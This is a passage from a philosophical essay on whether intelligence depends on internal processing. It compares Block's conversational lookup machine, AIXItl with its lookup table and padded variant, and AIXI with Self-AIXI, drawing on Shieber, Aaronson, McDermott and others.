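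### Block's lookup machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, Block replaces the test with a definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

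The machine works as follows:

1. A person can type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. Programmers list all those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
2. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence.
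3. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

Block's premises are that the machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type in the hour, and that it nevertheless has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that this capacity is not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent, on his view, depends partly on the information processing behind it, a thesis he calls psychologism.

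The second premise is the controversial one. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games look brilliant but are no evidence that Jones is brilliant. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing is elementary.

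Psychologism allows intelligent beings to think in different ways. Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do, but whose minds work as if their designers had made different engineering choices. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. The thesis excludes only some kinds of processing, and Block doesn't say exactly which, beyond requiring a certain "richness".

*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. This reply can't distinguish a program from its padded variant, because the two take the same action after every history.

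### How large the table would be

Block assumes that there are about $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives $10^{1500}$ strings. A smaller version stores only one reply to each remark, so the number of conversations depends only on the judge's remarks. If the judge types half the sentences, about $10^{750}$ conversations remain. Even six remarks from the judge allow about $10^{90}$ conversations, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

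In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. If every region of the smallest physically meaningful size stored one bit, the universe would hold fewer than $10^{200}$ bits, or about $2^{670}$. English text carries about one bit per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations. The table could therefore cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. A universe with $10^{1000}$ times as much storage could cover only about 800 words.

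Signals also take time to travel through the table, so a larger table holds more replies but takes longer to return one. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, includes this delay and finds a limit of about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

### Whether the size matters

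Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, but denies that this undermines the Turing test in practice. Suppose a judge picks tests at random from all possible ones. A machine that would fail more than half of all possible tests has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing at least 75 out of 100, and at most about a 1 in $10^{27}$ chance of passing at least 750 out of 1,000. Storing replies to half of all possible tests would take more memory than the universe has, although storing replies to only the tests the judge chose would take little. A machine that keeps passing is therefore almost certainly not looking up its replies.

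The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the size of the lookup table increases exponentially with the length of the conversation. He reports a view on which a compact and efficient program that passed the same test would differ from the table, because to explain how it could be so small, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. The difference between exponential and moderate growth would then separate machines without minds from machines with them. Aaronson finds this view extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

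Block had already replied to both kinds of objection. A definition of intelligence is a claim about a concept, so a logically possible counterexample refutes it even if nobody could build one. Pruss (2024) makes the same point about a table of one person's answers, which we couldn't build either. The definition could also require an intelligent speaker to avoid exponential growth, but that is a condition on the process, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. The condition is also hard to state. If delaying the growth for long enough is sufficient, some variant of Block's machine might qualify, but if the growth must never happen, people might not qualify, since human thinking may only delay it too.

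Shieber and Block can both be right, because passing a long test can be excellent evidence of an intelligent process even if intelligence doesn't consist in passing. The dispute over AIXI and its padded copy is about what intelligence consists in, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone could build the agents. Physical size also wouldn't prevent someone from building an agent with a short enough life.

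### AIXItl and its lookup table

Suppose AIXItl, with the limits of 20 bits and a million steps used earlier, runs for ten cycles, and each cycle has two possible actions and two possible responses. The responses it has received determine its past actions, so a table needs only one entry for each sequence of responses. The table therefore has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. Each entry is a single bit, for left or right, so the whole table fits into 128 bytes.

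Someone could fill in the table by running AIXItl once for each entry, at about $10^{12}$ steps each. After AIXItl's initial proof search, filling the table takes about 12 days on a machine that runs a billion steps per second. The finished table then gives each action in a few steps, while AIXItl would take 17 minutes. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind? (2021)* makes the general point that, with enough memory, a lookup table reduces computing to a minimum.

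Over these ten cycles, the table and AIXItl take the same actions and earn the same rewards. But the table doesn't run any candidate programs or compare their estimates of future reward. If Block is right, AIXItl could be intelligent while its table is not, provided AIXItl's search is rich enough to count as intelligent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes this kind of conclusion. Suppose a program models a person's mind accurately. In each turn, it reads a remark, works out a reply and updates its memory. If the conversation has a fixed maximum length, one can turn this program into a table by steps that never change its replies. In outline:

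1. Replace the loop with a separate copy of its instructions for each turn. Compilers use a similar technique, called loop unrolling, to make programs faster.
2. In each copy, write a separate branch for every remark the judge could make at that point.
3. On each branch, the whole conversation so far is known, so work out the reply in advance and keep only the result.

McDermott asks which step makes the program stop being intelligent. None of the steps changes what it can do, and none seems to remove its mind. McDermott concludes that if the original program has beliefs and memories, so does the table, which is merely an optimised version of it with a short lifespan.

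The challenge is serious, but a series of small steps can connect things that really differ, as dusk connects day and night. The third step also changes when the searching happens, since AIXItl's table requires 12 days of it before the first action and none afterwards. Block could say that the intelligence belongs to that search, just as the pun belongs to the programmer. McDermott could answer that it doesn't matter when the search happened. Padding doesn't raise this problem, because the padded variant does all its searching just before each action.

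### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Two agents can also reach nearly the same results by different methods that are both elaborate. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of AIXI's planning with predictions of its own behaviour. After a history $h$, the two agents choose

$$\text{AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h, a) \qquad\qquad \text{Self-AIXI: } \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h, a).$$

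Both formulas use $\xi$, the weighted mixture of possible environments. $Q^*_\xi$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and the best possible actions from then on. AIXI has to plan through every possible future to calculate it. $Q^\zeta_\xi$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. $\zeta$ is a weighted mixture of policies, and the agent updates the weights by observing its own actions.

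Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 now, or open a box that leads to a choice between 1 and 0. AIXI plans to take the 1, so it opens the box. Self-AIXI may at first predict only a 40% chance that it will take the 1, so it values the box at 0.4 and takes the 0.5. If the environment sometimes offers the same choice without the box, Self-AIXI takes the 1 every time and learns to predict that it will. Once it puts the chance at 90%, it values the box at 0.9 and opens it. Self-AIXI learns to predict each improvement in its own behaviour, so it can build on that improvement in later choices without planning far ahead.

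Catt and colleagues prove that the gap between Self-AIXI's expected reward and the highest achievable one shrinks to zero, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. Its universal intelligence score, measured from the current history onwards, therefore approaches AIXI's. The theorem requires that the mixture $\zeta$ include Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the gap not be much larger after actions the agent wouldn't normally choose. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second condition holds except in exotic cases.

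Even with the theorem, the two agents can disagree early on, as in the example of the box, and may later choose different actions that are equally good. Self-AIXI in its ideal form is no easier to run than AIXI, because both are uncomputable.

| Pair | Do they take the same actions? | What happens to the original process? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXItl and its lookup table | Yes, until the table's last cycle | Stored results replace it |
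| AIXItl and its padded variant | Yes, in every cycle | It still runs in full, with idle steps added |
| AIXI and Self-AIXI | Not always, but the gap in expected reward shrinks | Self-prediction replaces most of the planning |

AIXI differs from Self-AIXI as people differ from Block's Martians. The two agents use different processes, but neither is a simple lookup, so the difference gives no reason to call only one of them intelligent. A score based on behaviour can already compare them where their actions differ.

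### Why padding is the weaker case

Block's argument depends on what the lookup machine lacks, but a padded variant has everything the original has. The padded AIXItl completes the original's whole search before it starts counting. If the original process is rich enough for intelligence, so is the process inside the padded program. To deny that the padded program is intelligent, one would have to hold that adding an irrelevant process can remove intelligence.

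The argument from compactness gives the same result. A counting loop adds only a few dozen symbols, so if a program's small size is evidence of concepts and reasoning inside it, the padded copy's size is almost equally good evidence. But a rule that excluded all programs with exponential running time could wrongly exclude the padded copy along with the lookup machine, because padding that doubles in every cycle makes the running time grow exponentially. The lookup machine needs its enormous memory because it lacks the better method that the padded copy uses. For padding that only doubles the running time, Aaronson cautions that differences as small as that between $n$ and $2n$ steps depend too much on details of the model and the technology to matter much philosophically.

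A program can be slow without having a separate idle loop. An interpreter, a program that runs other programs, might take ten steps to carry out each step of AIXItl. Block suggested that a similar arrangement could make a difference, because a robot whose computer worked from a description of someone's psychological mechanisms might act exactly like that person without thinking. It would only be deducing what the person would do. Shieber reports that Block later said this claim went too far. Even if it were true, it would count equally against AIXItl and its padded variant, since both run their candidates inside another program.

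### Waste as a defect

The opposing view is that intelligence includes using computation well. Block cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. On this view, a padded program is less intelligent than the original for the same reason that blind search is less intelligent than insight.

Insight often saves work. Someone asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100 can add them one at a time, which takes 99 additions, or notice that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. The second method shows an understanding of the problem that the first doesn't. Suppose one program adds the numbers one at a time, while another uses the pairs, finishes after 3 steps and then does nothing for 96. Both give the same answer after 99 steps, so the total number of steps doesn't distinguish them, although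 only one uses the shortcut. Extra steps are a sign of poor understanding when a program needs them because it lacks a better method, but padding adds steps that the program doesn't need.

The small lookup table uses 128 bytes and a few steps per action, so it wastes far less computation than AIXItl, but it doesn't search or compare anything. If something about the table is unintelligent, it can't be wasted computation. Counting the 12 days it took to build the table would raise its total computation, but those days went to running AIXItl's search, which is the part that looks most like thinking.

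Another version of the objection concerns self-knowledge. A person who counted to a million before every answer, for no reason, would seem to lack some insight into their own thinking, because we expect people to notice such a habit and be able to drop it. Neither AIXItl nor its padded variant can inspect its own code and remove a useless loop, so the two programs share this limitation, although only the padded variant contains such a loop.

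One can still define intelligence so that any waste counts against it, as some of the scores that account for resource use do. Under Block's psychologism, some facts about the process matter, but ranking the padded program lower also requires assuming that the number of idle steps is one of them. Block's argument doesn't support this assumption, since it concerns only whether a system has thought or reason at all. Without a deadline or another practical drawback to the padding, it seems clearer to keep efficiency separate from intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do.

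### Judging a policy and judging a design

A design is a way of producing policies, and it can produce different ones when someone changes the goal, the available compute or the machine. When two programs implement the same policy, one may still be a much better design than the other.

The lookup table can respond to a change in the rewards during its ten cycles, because it stores what AIXItl would do after every sequence of rewards it could receive. If its owner wanted the agent to run for 20 cycles instead, AIXItl would need one number changed and the set-up repeated. A table for 20 cycles has 1,048,575 entries, and running AIXItl to fill them in would take about 33 years. A third possible action, or a goal that doesn't appear in the reward signal, would also require a new table, and only the entries that happened to stay the same could be reused.

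The padded AIXItl does much better by this standard. Changing its goal or lifetime produces a padded version of what the same change to the original would produce, so the two designs adapt equally well as long as time doesn't matter.

When the computing budget is limited, padding can change which policy a design produces, even though it makes no difference to a fixed policy. Suppose a machine allows $2 \times 10^{12}$ steps per cycle, and the padding always uses half of them. The original can raise the time limit for its candidates from one million steps to two million. The padded version has to keep the limit at one million, so it can never follow a candidate that needs 1.5 million steps. The highest claim that the original can justify is therefore always at least as high as the padded version's. This doesn't guarantee more reward in every environment, but it is an advantage in the terms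 of Hutter's theorem.

A faster machine doesn't remove this disadvantage if the padding still takes half of every budget, but if the padding is a fixed number of steps, its share shrinks as budgets grow. Deleting the padding loop, as some compilers would, makes the designs equal again. The table can't be repaired this way because it no longer contains AIXItl's method.

Designs can also differ in practice when their ideal versions converge. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation, which learned to predict itself, did better in three and equally well in the other two. Planning starts again after each new observation, whereas learning stores earlier work for later use. Reusing that work would make no difference with unlimited computation, but on an ordinary computer it leaves more time for choosing the next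 action.
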